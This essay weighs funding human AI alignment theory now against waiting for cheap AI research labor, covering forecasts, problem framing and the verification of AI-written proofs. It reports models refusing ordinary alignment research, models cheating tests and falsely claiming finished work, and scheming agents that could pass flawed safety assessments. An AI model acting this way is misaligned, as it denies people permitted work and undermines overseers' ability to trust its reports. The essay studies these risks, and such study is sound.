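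Another question is whether AI research can be trusted. One reader of Leike's essay objected that science corrects its errors because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model will tend to make the same ones. Leike replied that people would still evaluate the important results for a while. That requires people who can evaluate theory, and a grant for theory now helps to train them. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) rejects the view that current alignment is good enough for AI to take over the remaining work, and lists dishonesty and reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how people score it, among the unsolved problems.

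### AI may take over capability research first

Even if AI systems become excellent theorists, they may do so too late. Work that makes AI more capable has better feedback than alignment theory, since developers can look at benchmark scores, training costs or revenue. Developers can also recover from failures in this work and try again. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* argues that AI will be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so by default an intelligence explosion will come before anyone has solved the necessary philosophical problems. The paper is about other problems that AI may bring, such as the treatment of AI systems, but its argument also applies to alignment theory.

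Leike saw this risk in 2022. He expected AI to automate machine learning research and alignment research at around the same time, because the daily work is so similar. The similarity holds for alignment experiments, but his argument is less reassuring about theory. In 2026 he wrote that AI had begun to improve itself and that people might not have much time to work out how to align a superintelligence.

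AI alignment research could be very fast and still come too late. Suppose, for illustration, that AI can do most capability research from January 2028 and good alignment theory from July 2028, and that in April a developer builds a system that needs a new alignment method. The AI theorists might finish two years of human work in a day in July, but the method would still be three months late. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* makes the more general point that trouble follows if advanced AI takes N years and the safety research takes N + 5, even when progress is gradual.

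In the replies to Leike's 2022 proposal, one commenter gave about even odds to such a gap, with self-improvement becoming critical before AI had made progress on alignment. In a forecast from around April 2026, David Africa separately estimated how fast AI would take over different kinds of alignment work. In his moderate case, people can hand over open-ended experimental work by mid-2027, but not a full cycle of research. In his aggressive case, where time horizons double every 90 days or so, researchers would by then mostly or entirely be managing AIs. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, much closer to the aggressive case than to the seven months in his conservative one. Faster progress would make AI theorists available sooner, but developers would also need their results sooner.

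People could widen the window by slowing AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that roughly 1,337 employees of AI companies have asked the US government, in a statement, to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If that effort succeeds, premise 2 becomes much more likely to hold, and waiting becomes much safer.

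### Cheap results still need checking

Few people dispute that AI labor will be cheap per hour, but its value is harder to estimate. According to an informal poll that Leike mentions, alignment managers at Anthropic would have given up 10% to 25% of their staff around November 2025 to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. That is a high value for software, but the tools were still far from replacing the staff. Models have improved greatly since then.

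But a foundation wants to buy results that people can rely on. Suppose a human theorist produces a result for $50,000, checking it takes $5,000 of an expert's time, and half of the results are good. Each good result then costs $110,000. Now suppose an AI produces a result for $50, but checking it still costs $5,000 and only one result in 20 is good. Each good result then costs $101,000, which is only 8% less, even though producing a result has become a thousand times cheaper.

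These numbers are invented, and better ones could favor AI by a wide margin. If half of the AI's results were good, each good one would cost about $10,000. If a computer can check the result, as it can for a formal proof, checking costs almost nothing. AI assistants can also help with the checking, especially when they point out a flaw, because an expert can then confirm it. When an assistant reports no flaws, the expert still doesn't know whether there are any.

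*Preparing for Automated Alignment* points out that people are already poor at catching errors in what models write. It describes a proposal to give AI safety researchers faulty outputs without telling them, to see whether they notice. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form. We can therefore still only guess what a reliable check would cost, and the savings from using AI theorists depend mostly on that cost.

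The price of AI labor could also rise. Clark's newsletter discusses an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing power might become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years as demand from AI systems grows. In the example, a tenfold increase would raise the cost of an AI result from $50 to $500 and the cost of a good AI result to $110,000, the same as a good result from a human theorist. AI would keep most of its cost advantage where results are cheap to check.

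### Who will set AI to work on alignment?

Wei Dai objected to Hanson's advice to save on the grounds that plenty of other people will fund alignment once the danger is obvious. A foundation that saved its money would then add a little to a large pool, at a time when alignment research might not be limited by money.

Cheap AI labor strengthens this objection in one way, because whatever the foundation can buy cheaply in 2028, others can buy too. Suppose there are 10 units of human theory and 100,000 units of AI labor that others are paying for. In the multiplying model, a grant that adds 10 units of theory raises the chance of success by about 0.5 percentage points. Saving the money to buy 1,000 units of AI labor later raises it by only about 0.01 points. In the adding model, saving does better than the grant, but by then both gains are negligible.

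The objection assumes that others will pay for AI labor on alignment, but the developers who own the best systems may not. They already employ many capable researchers and assign only a small share to alignment. A developer that thinks it can't spare people from the race today will probably think the same about its AI researchers, particularly if its nearest competitor is a few months behind. Developers may answer that models are not yet dangerous and that they will shift effort to alignment when it matters. Critics say this would be more credible if the companies were more cautious now.

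A small share may be enough, however. Suppose 50 of a developer's 1,000 researchers work on alignment. If the developer later runs AI systems that do the work of 100,000 researchers and keeps alignment's share at 5%, alignment gets the equivalent of 5,000 researchers. Capability research gets the equivalent of 95,000, so whether 5,000 is enough depends on how much harder alignment becomes as the systems improve. Capability research may also run short of computing power for experiments before alignment theory does, in which case the developer would give up less capability progress by moving some AI labor to theory.

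The foundation could pay for alignment work that developers don't do, but only if someone will sell it the AI labor. A developer might keep its strongest research systems for its own use for months, possibly the months that matter most, and the foundation's money would not get it access. An advance agreement in which a developer promises to reserve some of its AI labor for outside alignment work would therefore support premise 5 more than additional funding would.

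This doesn't automatically favor the grant, because a developer that won't spend AI labor on alignment may also ignore a theorist's paper. But the paper already exists, and using a finished result takes less effort than producing one.

### Funding no theory and funding less

The argument that the foundation should fund no alignment theory now fails if even one of its five premises is false for a single good project. Premise 4 is especially open to challenge, because AI researchers might get much further with a precise problem and a list of failed strategies than without them. Even Hanson told Wei Dai that a few people should work now on any problem we will eventually need to solve, if only to keep track of it and warn the rest of us.

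Concluding that the foundation should fund less theory, and different theory, requires much weaker assumptions. Premises 1 to 4 need only be likely to hold for the projects it drops. Further variations on failed strategies are good candidates for dropping, since an AI could generate and test them even if it were bad at choosing problems. This conclusion also doesn't need premise 5 if the money has another good use today, such as alignment experiments. Somebody will still have to pay to run the AI researchers later, but the money doesn't have to come from the foundation's savings.

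The argument applies more strongly to grants for training new theorists than to grants for experienced ones. Someone who starts learning the field in 2027 may not do important work until 2030, when premises 1 and 3 are more likely to be true. The case for funding that training then depends less on the theorems the person might prove than on whether anyone will need a human who can judge an AI's theorems.

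## The argument that unfinished theory directs later AI work

The case for waiting assumes that AIs doing research will not depend much on what people worked out beforehand. Vladimir Nesov (2025) disputed this in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. Agent foundations, for example, is the mathematical study of how a goal-directed system should reason and decide, and people might need decades to turn it into anything practical. Nesov argued that such research could still be useful even if powerful AI is only a few years away, because AIs might take it over and finish it.

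The argument needs five premises:

1. People can direct AI researchers toward an idea only as far as someone already understands it well enough to describe it.
2. Where nobody has described an idea, people must rely on the AI's own choice of direction.
3. For some time, that choice will be worse, or harder to trust, than a choice people have helped to make.
4. Theory that is nowhere near finished still adds to the ideas people can describe.
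5. Somebody will put capable AI researchers to work on those ideas while the results can still help.

Therefore, even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can be worth advancing now. Nesov doesn't state premises 3 and 5, which are the easiest to doubt.

Premise 1 is a matter of degree. A company could tell the AIs that do its research to find a way to make AI systems honest, but the AIs would then have to decide what honesty means for a machine that knows things people don't. They have less to decide if people have already settled part of this. Nesov adds that some kinds of alignment work, such as looking inside language models, have near-term uses, so people will probably understand them well enough to hand over to AIs anyway. Agent foundations has few such uses, so without deliberate effort people may not be able to offer it as a direction.

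Nesov's title claims only that short timelines don't lower the value of this research. For theory and AI labor to be complements, AI labor must raise that value. Suppose an agenda would take people thirty years and powerful AI arrives in four. Without AI researchers, two years of theory now would achieve nothing, because nobody would finish the job. If AI researchers could do the last 28 years' worth of work but not the first two, the job would get done only if people had done those first two. If AI researchers could do all thirty, the two years of human work would save them perhaps a few hours. So whether theory and AI labor are complements depends largely on whether the early part of an agenda is a different kind of work from the rest.

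### What theorists leave for AI researchers

A definition gives an AI researcher something to aim for. In the vault problem, Christiano and colleagues distinguished an honest reporter from one that only passes every test people can check. A researcher without that distinction might stop once a reporter passed every test. Today's models can easily explain the difference, but they may have read about it. It is less clear whether they would have thought of it themselves, because no test result would have prompted them to.

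Other definitions are still missing. A language model can behave as if it had a character, or persona, and researchers want to know whether a model that does something terrible is really malicious or just playing a role. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said he doesn't know what those words mean but will try to find out. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) lists several ways to define "persona" precisely: a state that training tends to settle into, a hidden factor behind many traits, or a cluster in the model's internal activity. An AI could write out all of these definitions in minutes and run experiments on each. Even if every version produced correct results, people would still have to decide which one captures their worry.

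Resolution's launch announcement suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Irving is nevertheless hopeful about alignment, because few people have tried to define its core concepts well and some good definitions may be easy to find. If so, a theorist funded today could find them quickly, but AI may soon be able to as well.

A framed problem is more specific than a definition, since it gives an AI researcher a question to answer. One example is the conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC hopes to explain why trained neural networks behave as they do, in a form a computer can use even if no person can follow it. That would be hopeless if networks did surprising things for no reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in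 mathematics always have a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s rather than the expected 10%, there ought to be an explanation. ARC found that some researchers shared this intuition and others didn't, and that the claim was difficult to argue about because it was so vague.

ARC therefore turned it into a conjecture about circuits. Take a circuit that rearranges all the strings of 3n zeros and ones, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Suppose that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. This would be extremely unlikely in a random rearrangement. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a one in a thousand chance of an output that does too, so the chance that none of them does is less than one in 10^444. Any circuit with this property presumably has some special structure. ARC conjectures that there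 is a fast checking program that accepts every such circuit when given a suitable short hint about it, but that for 99% of random circuits, no hint makes the program accept.

ARC reached this version after several attempts. It began with circuits that output 1 on every input. That failed because many natural kinds of random circuit give the same output on almost every input, so the property isn't surprising. A checking program could also do well by trying a few inputs, without any explanation of the circuit. The next version used circuits with twice as many input bits as output bits that never output all zeros, which fixed the second problem but not the first. If the 99% in the current version were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a famous statement in complexity theory that ARC believes is false.

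Once ARC had published the conjecture, people outside ARC could work on it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows how a plausible extra assumption would strengthen it. ARC says that a disproof might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in ARC's sense and change its research direction.

AI has become very good at answering precise questions. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Fable after another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, suggested the problem. According to Scientific American, an AI also proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about networks of points and lines, after being given little more than an instruction not to give up. Mathematicians had stated both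 questions long before. An AI given ARC's first attempt would probably find its flaws faster than people did. But someone first had to see that ARC's whole approach depended on something like Gowers's principle, and then judge whether the surviving version still expressed that principle.

Partial results are the easiest of these products to replace. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC describes a simpler version of the problem it tried before circuits. It asked whether a short hint could always reveal why a random network of points and lines had far more triangles than expected by chance. ARC proved that it could, but for a fairly uninteresting reason. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons with more sides and to permanents, which are computed from a table of numbers and are notoriously hard to calculate. ARC concluded that neither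 setting was rich enough and moved on.

An AI researcher could probably redo the triangle result for a few dollars, since it has an exact statement and a checkable proof. The result was most useful to ARC as a reason to try something else. By 2028 that benefit will already be part of the circuit conjecture, and the old proof will mainly help newcomers understand the definitions. Some partial results may stay useful for longer by filling gaps in other work. For example, Resolution hopes that the theory of how networks learn will show when in training to intervene, and that research on supervising strong models will show what the intervention should aim for.

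Negative results rule out an approach, or at least show what a successful one would have to overcome. One example is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Irving says could affect every method in which models help people supervise stronger models, including several that companies hope to scale up. Barnes's team found it only after fixing a series of other flaws in human debates, and Irving says he didn't fully understand it until a couple of years ago. The problem is now easy to model mathematically. But an AI team that experimented only with today's models might never run into it, even if the team kept improving debate on every available test, because those models can't sustain a long enough debate.

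Such results can also be useful to people who never instruct an AI researcher. Reed, who interviewed Irving, notes that showing a fundamental obstacle to an alignment method could justify slowing AI development.

A negative result is more useful when it comes with an explanation. Irving thinks obfuscated arguments have a good chance of affecting today's methods once models are superhuman, but he allows that a different method might avoid the problem. An AI researcher might give up on debate if told only that it fails, but could look for a version that works if also told why.

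### Which parts of the work AI will take over first

Definitions and framed problems look harder for AI to replace than partial results, but this could change by 2028. In a March 2026 forecast, Africa, now a research scientist at Resolution, divides alignment research into four categories. He expects AI to take over a task sooner if the task is easy to specify, draws on few fields, and has plenty of training data, quick feedback and output that people can easily check.

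| Category | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Proving a lemma when the strategy is clear | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Proving a new property of a debate method | Rapid progress, with no obstacle likely to stop it soon |
| Formalization | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps a twofold improvement, but no great leap within 18 months |
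| Strategic judgment | Deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing | Probably the last to go; AI helps only at the margins |

Most partial results fall under the first two categories, and definitions and framed problems fall under formalization. Negative results are harder to classify, because finding a counterexample is technical work, but recognizing that it casts doubt on a whole family of methods takes judgment.

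Africa tentatively expected AI to take over well-specified theoretical work 6 to 12 months later than experimental work. AI has since settled several old conjectures, so this forecast already looks too cautious about mathematics, and AI may take over proofs no later than experiments.

His view of formalization matters more to Nesov's argument but has less evidence behind it. Three of the five research agendas he considered explicitly lacked the right precise questions, which suggests that formalization is their bottleneck. But Africa himself calls the quantitative evidence thin and asks for benchmarks. METR found that models went from clearly inadequate to borderline acceptable at a similar task, designing evaluations, in about a year. The forecast runs only until September 2027, so a foundation that plans to buy AI labor at the end of 2028 can't infer from it that AI will still be poor at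 framing problems then.

People may also need less strategic judgment than Africa's fourth category suggests. Some of the optimists whose views he collected thought this judgment was unnecessary, not that AI would supply it, because many independent pieces of ordinary evidence could show that a system was safe. AI could then produce most of that evidence. But if aligning a superintelligence requires an argument that people could not have worked out, no amount of ordinary evidence will be enough.

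Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the work differently in *Three types of automated alignment work*. Empirical research means designing and running experiments with a given idea of what alignment is. Conceptual research means improving that idea, including how to measure progress toward alignment. Direct alignment work means making a particular system more aligned, for instance by checking its training data. Cotton-Barratt counts designing a benchmark as conceptual work, because AI could automate the rest of an experiment without automating the benchmark design. People usually think of benchmark design as empirical work, and it is often the hardest part.

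An AI that can improve other AI systems can probably also improve their scores on an alignment benchmark. Cotton-Barratt argues that if such AI labor becomes plentiful before AI is good at conceptual work, it becomes more important for people to specify which metrics researchers should try to improve, which supports the case that human theory and AI labor are complements.

Choosing the wrong metric also becomes more harmful. Irving describes training a Go program to beat one opponent of fixed strength. The program learns tricks that work against that opponent, becomes worse at Go and loses badly to a strong player. An alignment benchmark could be like the weak opponent. Cotton-Barratt points out that people may be better at training aligned systems than at measuring how aligned they are. If so, following their best guess about training could work better than having AI maximize the best available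 score.

Cotton-Barratt's argument supports Nesov's conclusion for only some kinds of theory. A definition of deception that experimenters can use in 2027 clearly complements cheap experiments. A half-finished theory of rational agents is less clearly a complement, because an AI researcher would have to do much more conceptual work before anyone could use it in an experiment.

### What the time could buy instead

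The commenter Charbel-Raphaël accepted that giving a future AI half a paper on decision theory is probably better than giving it nothing, but he doubted that the benefit justifies the time. If powerful AI is months or a few years away, working on theory leaves less time for monitoring current systems, studying how they work internally or coordinating governments. He guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful in practice.

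He gave no calculation for the factor of ten, but the objection works without one. Even if Nesov is right about the value of a theory grant, the money may do more good elsewhere. Much depends on when people need the alternative. Monitoring for a model that companies will use in 2027 has to be developed before the AI labor of 2028 is available. It may also protect the research that AIs do later, since Nesov's plan fails if they secretly sabotage that research. But a large experiment that nobody needs until 2029 is a weaker candidate for funding than theory, because AI will soon run experiments cheaply.

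Less work is also being done on theory than on experiments. Irving says that the AI companies do hardly any theory, so an additional theorist may add more than an additional experimenter. That is a reason to fund some theory, though a weak one if the theory isn't making progress.

Charbel-Raphaël also feared that if agent foundations points in the wrong direction, automated researchers who start from it may entrench its errors. He suggested giving them less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and how to verify results. Another commenter, Mis-Understandings, similarly wanted people to work out how to verify an approach and whether it can ultimately succeed.

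But theorists produce this kind of guidance too. ARC has stated what would make it abandon its approach, which is more useful than an enthusiastic research program with no such condition. Without new human guidance, AI researchers would still have read what people published before. If some of it is wrong, a good negative result from 2027 could stop them from building on it.

Mis-Understandings objected that Nesov assumes the approaches that suit human researchers also suit AI researchers, when the most promising direction for an AI might be one that no person would think of. AI agents at Anthropic beat experienced researchers' ideas, which is a hint of this, though only for failures that people could already measure. It is therefore safer to treat a human agenda as one option among several than to commit all the available AI labor to it.

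Theorists also have a motive to believe Nesov's argument. Charbel-Raphaël pointed out that people who have invested years in long-term research will look for reasons why it still matters, and another commenter called the argument a way to feel better about what one is already doing. Having a motive to believe the argument doesn't make it false, and experimenters and AI companies have motives too. For example, a company that expects AI to solve alignment later has a convenient reason not to slow down now.

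A better test is whether theorists change what they do. If the purpose of theory is now to direct AI researchers, theorists should spend less time on routine lemmas and more on recording their assumptions, failed attempts and reasons for choosing a problem. Funders have more reason to be suspicious of a theorist who cites Nesov but works exactly as before.

### Who will work on an unpopular idea?

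A good agenda helps AI researchers only if they work on it. Nikola Jurkovic, whose comment received the most votes, argued that a company will probably not assign AI researchers to an idea its leaders don't respect. Theorists should therefore make their work credible and agree widely on how it would help, or it will probably be wasted. Jurkovic saw some hope that AI researchers might recognize the value of a neglected idea themselves and persuade their managers. But if they can be trusted to do that, premise 3 is already doubtful.

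The researcher John Wentworth thought Jurkovic was wrong to focus on company leaders. He argued that no company had a lasting lead, and that if even one kept selling access to its best models, outsiders could use those models on whatever they liked. Theorists should then, in his view, learn to work well with AI models that do research instead of trying to win over those leaders.

Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies have far more computing power. Once AI can automate research, they may devote most of that power to their own projects, and outside researchers will not be able to keep up. Wentworth doubted that computing power would be the main limit on alignment research. He also saw no reason for every company to stop selling its models, since developing a model and using one well are different skills.

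Thane Ruthenis argued that a company might stop offering a model to the public if people could use it for serious cyberattacks, or if the company could make more money by using the model itself. It might also sell access only to large customers it had vetted. Ruthenis added that if progress sped up enough, a model 90 days behind the best could be as far behind it as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

METR currently estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would make the gap much smaller than that. At that rate, a model 90 days behind the best one has a bit more than half its time horizon, and a model six months behind has about a third. These gaps matter, but outsiders would still have very capable AI researchers. The gaps would grow if progress inside the companies kept accelerating.

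Events since the exchange have partly supported both Wentworth and Ruthenis. Outsiders can use very strong models, but in June 2026 Resolution said that some of the best would not be widely available for significant periods after their development, and that companies might refuse to share them with independent organizations that lack good security. This is one reason its founders wanted a large organization. They aimed to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times as much later if automation worked, because they expected to use a lot of AI labor. A single theorist with a neglected idea is much less likely to get access to the restricted models.

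Even when outsiders have access, the model may refuse to help. Irving says Fable treated an ordinary question about his rental contract as a cyberattack. Africa reports that Claude refused too much alignment research at the UK's AI Security Institute. A theorist studying how a model might deceive people is more likely to be refused than someone trying to improve a benchmark score.

So premise 5 is reasonably safe to assume for an agenda that a company or a well-funded outside group already takes seriously. If neither does, a foundation that pays for the theory may also have to pay for the AI labor to continue it, or find someone else who will.

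### An AI that frames problems better than people

Nesov's argument fails if AIs become better than people at choosing research directions and people have good reason to trust their choices, because premise 3 would then be false. A human description of an idea would be at best a suggestion, which the AI could improve or discard. The AI could find the missing definition of a persona, discover whether debate has a fatal flaw and decide which conjecture ARC should have posed, so theory from 2027 would save it only a little time.

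Cotton-Barratt thinks that building an AI that does conceptual alignment research well would come close to solving the alignment problem, because it could also help prepare for automating the other kinds of alignment work and help people judge how much confidence the results deserve. Such an AI would make today's theory redundant, but a funder should welcome that because the larger problem would be nearly solved.

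If an AI frames problems better than people but can't be trusted, it might choose a direction for reasons it conceals, or it might be honestly and persuasively wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are concerned about the second kind of error, which increases the need for people who can judge the results. Directions that people worked out independently would still be useful in this case, if only to show where the AI's proposals differ and what it needs to explain.

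It is hard to say how soon the limiting case could arrive. Resolution's founders, who are betting heavily on automation, wrote in June 2026 that models certainly lacked the judgment of the best human researchers. But Irving doesn't expect AI to stay years behind on tasks that are hard to score, because companies keep finding ways to collect data on them. Africa suggests that research taste might come from reasoning and search, in which case it could improve suddenly. Better tools for testing whether a formalization makes correct predictions would also help, by making problem framing more like the technical work AI already does well. However, Carlsmith warns that such advances may come too late in a rapid acceleration of AI research to help with alignment.

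Human theory may help bring this case about. Cotton-Barratt's suggestions for automating conceptual research include collecting training data and building benchmarks. A record of how ARC proposed, challenged and replaced its formulations could serve both purposes, because it contains judgments that a finished theorem leaves out. Nesov likewise describes current human research as data for aligning later AI research. A theorist who keeps such records could help AI learn to frame problems even if the AI never uses the theorist's ideas.

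The value of a grant made now depends heavily on the gap between when AI becomes good at developing ideas and when it becomes good at choosing them. If the gap lasts three years, AI researchers could do an enormous amount of work on directions that people chose, and one good definition could affect all of it. If it lasts three weeks, hardly anyone will have time to use the definition before the AI can supply a better one. Africa's categories suggest that there will be a gap, but neither his forecast nor METR's measurements show how long it will last. Its length matters least for definitions or negative results that experimenters can already use in 2027.

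## The argument that human understanding limits the use of AI-produced theory

A second argument that human theory and AI labor are complements is that AI-produced theory is useful only if someone can tell good results from bad ones, and people learn to do that by doing theory. After two years on the vault problem, a theorist leaves behind definitions and a list of failed strategies, but also knows the problem well and may be one of the few people who can tell whether an AI's solution to it is any good. Theory done now will therefore raise the value of the theory that AIs produce later.

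This is the multiplicative model with human judgment as the scarce input. Unlike Nesov's argument, it doesn't require anyone to use the theorist's ideas, so a grant that produces no usable result could still be worthwhile if it produces a good judge. But each step of the argument has exceptions, including a large one in mathematics in October 2026.

### Using results that nobody understands

On 6 October, OpenAI released AI-written proofs of 372 major results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood hardly any of them yet. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems no fast method can beat a standard approximation even slightly, unless P = NP. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help.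 Its central construction was unlike anything she knew, and she had to ask a model to piece together basic claims about it from all over the paper.

Other researchers can still use the result. OpenAI also supplied the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so someone studying an optimization problem can rely on the theorem without knowing why it is true. Mathematicians did much the same before AI. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, one of his field's central results. He trusted the proof's authors and, he hoped, other readers.

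So people can use a theorem without understanding its proof, as long as they know the statement is the one they want. Complexity theorists had known for many years what the Unique Games Conjecture meant and what would follow from it, but a theorem about alignment will often concern a concept that someone has only just defined.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose someone defines an honest reporter as one whose answers always match those of a careful person watching the vault's camera. An AI proves that a certain training method always produces honest reporters in this sense, and Lean verifies the proof. The theorem is true but useless, because this definition describes the bad reporter. Checking the proof again would never reveal the problem, so someone has to compare the definition with what people wanted from the reporter.

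Even in ordinary mathematics, Lean can accept a formal version of a proof whose written version is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0. When they asked ChatGPT to write the proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who knew only that the Lean version had passed might have believed the written proof too.

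Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written paper controls the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and the Lean proof still establishes the final theorem. But a mathematician who borrows the lemma from the paper is relying on a version that no computer has checked. Alignment researchers who build on an AI's partial results could easily rely on unchecked claims in the same way.

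Better tools should reduce this problem. *FaithSieve* (2026), for example, breaks a written proof into steps and requires each formal statement to match the step it represents. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, predicts that people will get better at expressing theorems in Lean and will eventually read, understand and repair the new proofs, but that this will take time.

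Checking whether a theorem matters is much harder for a computer than checking its proof. But the theorem and its definitions may fill one page while the proof fills a hundred, so a human judge can leave the proof to Lean and concentrate on whether the theorem matters.

The assumptions need the same attention. Resolution's founders hope to prove that certain training methods become safe given enough training and data, under assumptions that real neural networks may not strictly meet. Somebody then has to make a non-mathematical judgment about how much confidence the theorem justifies in a real system's safety.

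### How errors could survive review

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI researchers could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe without intending to deceive anyone. They imagine a company in which each generation of AI agents helps align the next. Agents and people together produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't "scheming" (pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, the company deploys that generation, which then helps assess its successor.

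Such an assessment depends on hard-to-supervise tasks, meaning tasks that have no clear test of success and on which people make systematic errors. One is deciding what an experiment shows about the system people care about. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers measure something else, such as its answers on an honesty test, and judge how far the result carries over. Another is combining many findings into a single estimate.

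Agents can get individual results wrong by misjudging what an experiment reveals. Companies train agents partly on human ratings, so if raters consistently miss a certain kind of mistake, the agents can learn to make it. Bowkis and colleagues point to existing models that misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished the task 29% of the time. People can still catch many errors like these, but may find it more difficult as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

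Combining findings can lead to a badly wrong conclusion even if every finding is right. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper reports a test that a harmless agent always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to 0.1%.

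Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming agent would pass every test. After ten passes, the probability of scheming is still about 17%. Another thousand papers based on the same theory would barely change that, whereas reducing the chance that the theory is wrong to 5% would lower the probability of scheming to about 5%. A person who notices the shared assumption and finds a way to test it would therefore help far more than additional AI labor of the same kind. An AI might notice the assumption too, but perhaps not if it learned to think about models the same way as the agents that wrote the papers.

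Human research contains errors of both kinds. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot:

- Training pushes AI systems toward work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so give the test away to the model taking it.
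- Agents that share a model, training methods and data are more likely to err together.
- Agents can produce far more research than people, which leaves more hidden connections between results and less time to review each one.
- A solution for a superhuman system may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

More human theorists would help with only some of these problems. They could divide up the reading, and someone who worked on a problem before the agents did might question an assumption that all the agents share. But experience doesn't help with an argument that people can't follow. And if a company trains its agents on theorists' approval, the agents may learn to make mistakes that theorists miss.

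Bowkis and colleagues are not very optimistic about human judges. They note that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light traveled through an invisible medium, the ether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's special relativity led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, a company might discover a similar shared error only after deploying a misaligned system. Choosing and training judges more carefully is therefore unlikely to be enough.

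They want agents that reliably do hard-to-supervise tasks themselves, and they see two ways to get them. One is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, which requires a much better understanding of when skills carry over. The other is to break a hard task into parts that people can judge. Existing methods for this, such as debate, have no good way to combine the parts when the evidence is correlated. Theorists could work on both problems now, so the paper supports funding some theory, but more for the methods it might produce than for the people it would train as judges.

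The argument doesn't establish how often serious errors would get past reviewers, or whether AI research would contain more of them than human research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to catch them with AI help. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results, and scoring these by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. If that worked, a few good judges might be able to evaluate a great deal of research.

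### Does good judgment come from doing theory?

In 1985, as a new graduate student, Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of Johan Håstad's proof of the switching lemma. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and he had none. He says he really understood the lemma only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

That fits the view that people learn to judge theory by doing it. But Fortnow came to understand some other theorems well just by working through early versions of their proofs, assuming each proof was wrong until he was convinced otherwise. Readers can now also ask an AI for help with a difficult step, as Moshkovitz did.

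Some expertise does seem necessary. A commenter on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* found language models useful only for questions the commenter could almost answer already, because the models usually gave several convincing wrong answers before a right one. The commenter called the models a "competence multiplier" and said that some people's competence may be negative, in which case the models make their work worse. Models have improved a lot since then, so wrong answers are probably rarer, though the remaining ones may be more convincing.

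In a more extreme example, Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if AI systems divided the job into small parts and debated the difficult points in front of them. But he suggests testing whether physicists from outside string theory could, with AI help, reproduce recent results that the AI has never seen. If they could, alignment researchers might be able to recruit judges from mathematics and computer science when needed, without funders having to support those judges through years of alignment theory first.

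Resolution's founders think that deciding which theorems to prove and which experiments to run depends on tacit knowledge, which people currently acquire through long experience and intensive mentorship. They plan to hire people who already have this knowledge rather than people who would need much mentoring, and they want to collect data that would help models acquire it. If they can help models acquire it quickly, the advantage of human judges may not last long.

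I think the weakest part of the argument is the assumption that experience leads to good judgment. A mathematician who misjudges an approach usually finds out when the proof fails, but someone who spends ten years on a misguided definition of agency may never get such clear evidence of the mistake. So people learn least from experience in the conceptual areas where AI researchers will most need human judges.

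### Too many papers for the judges

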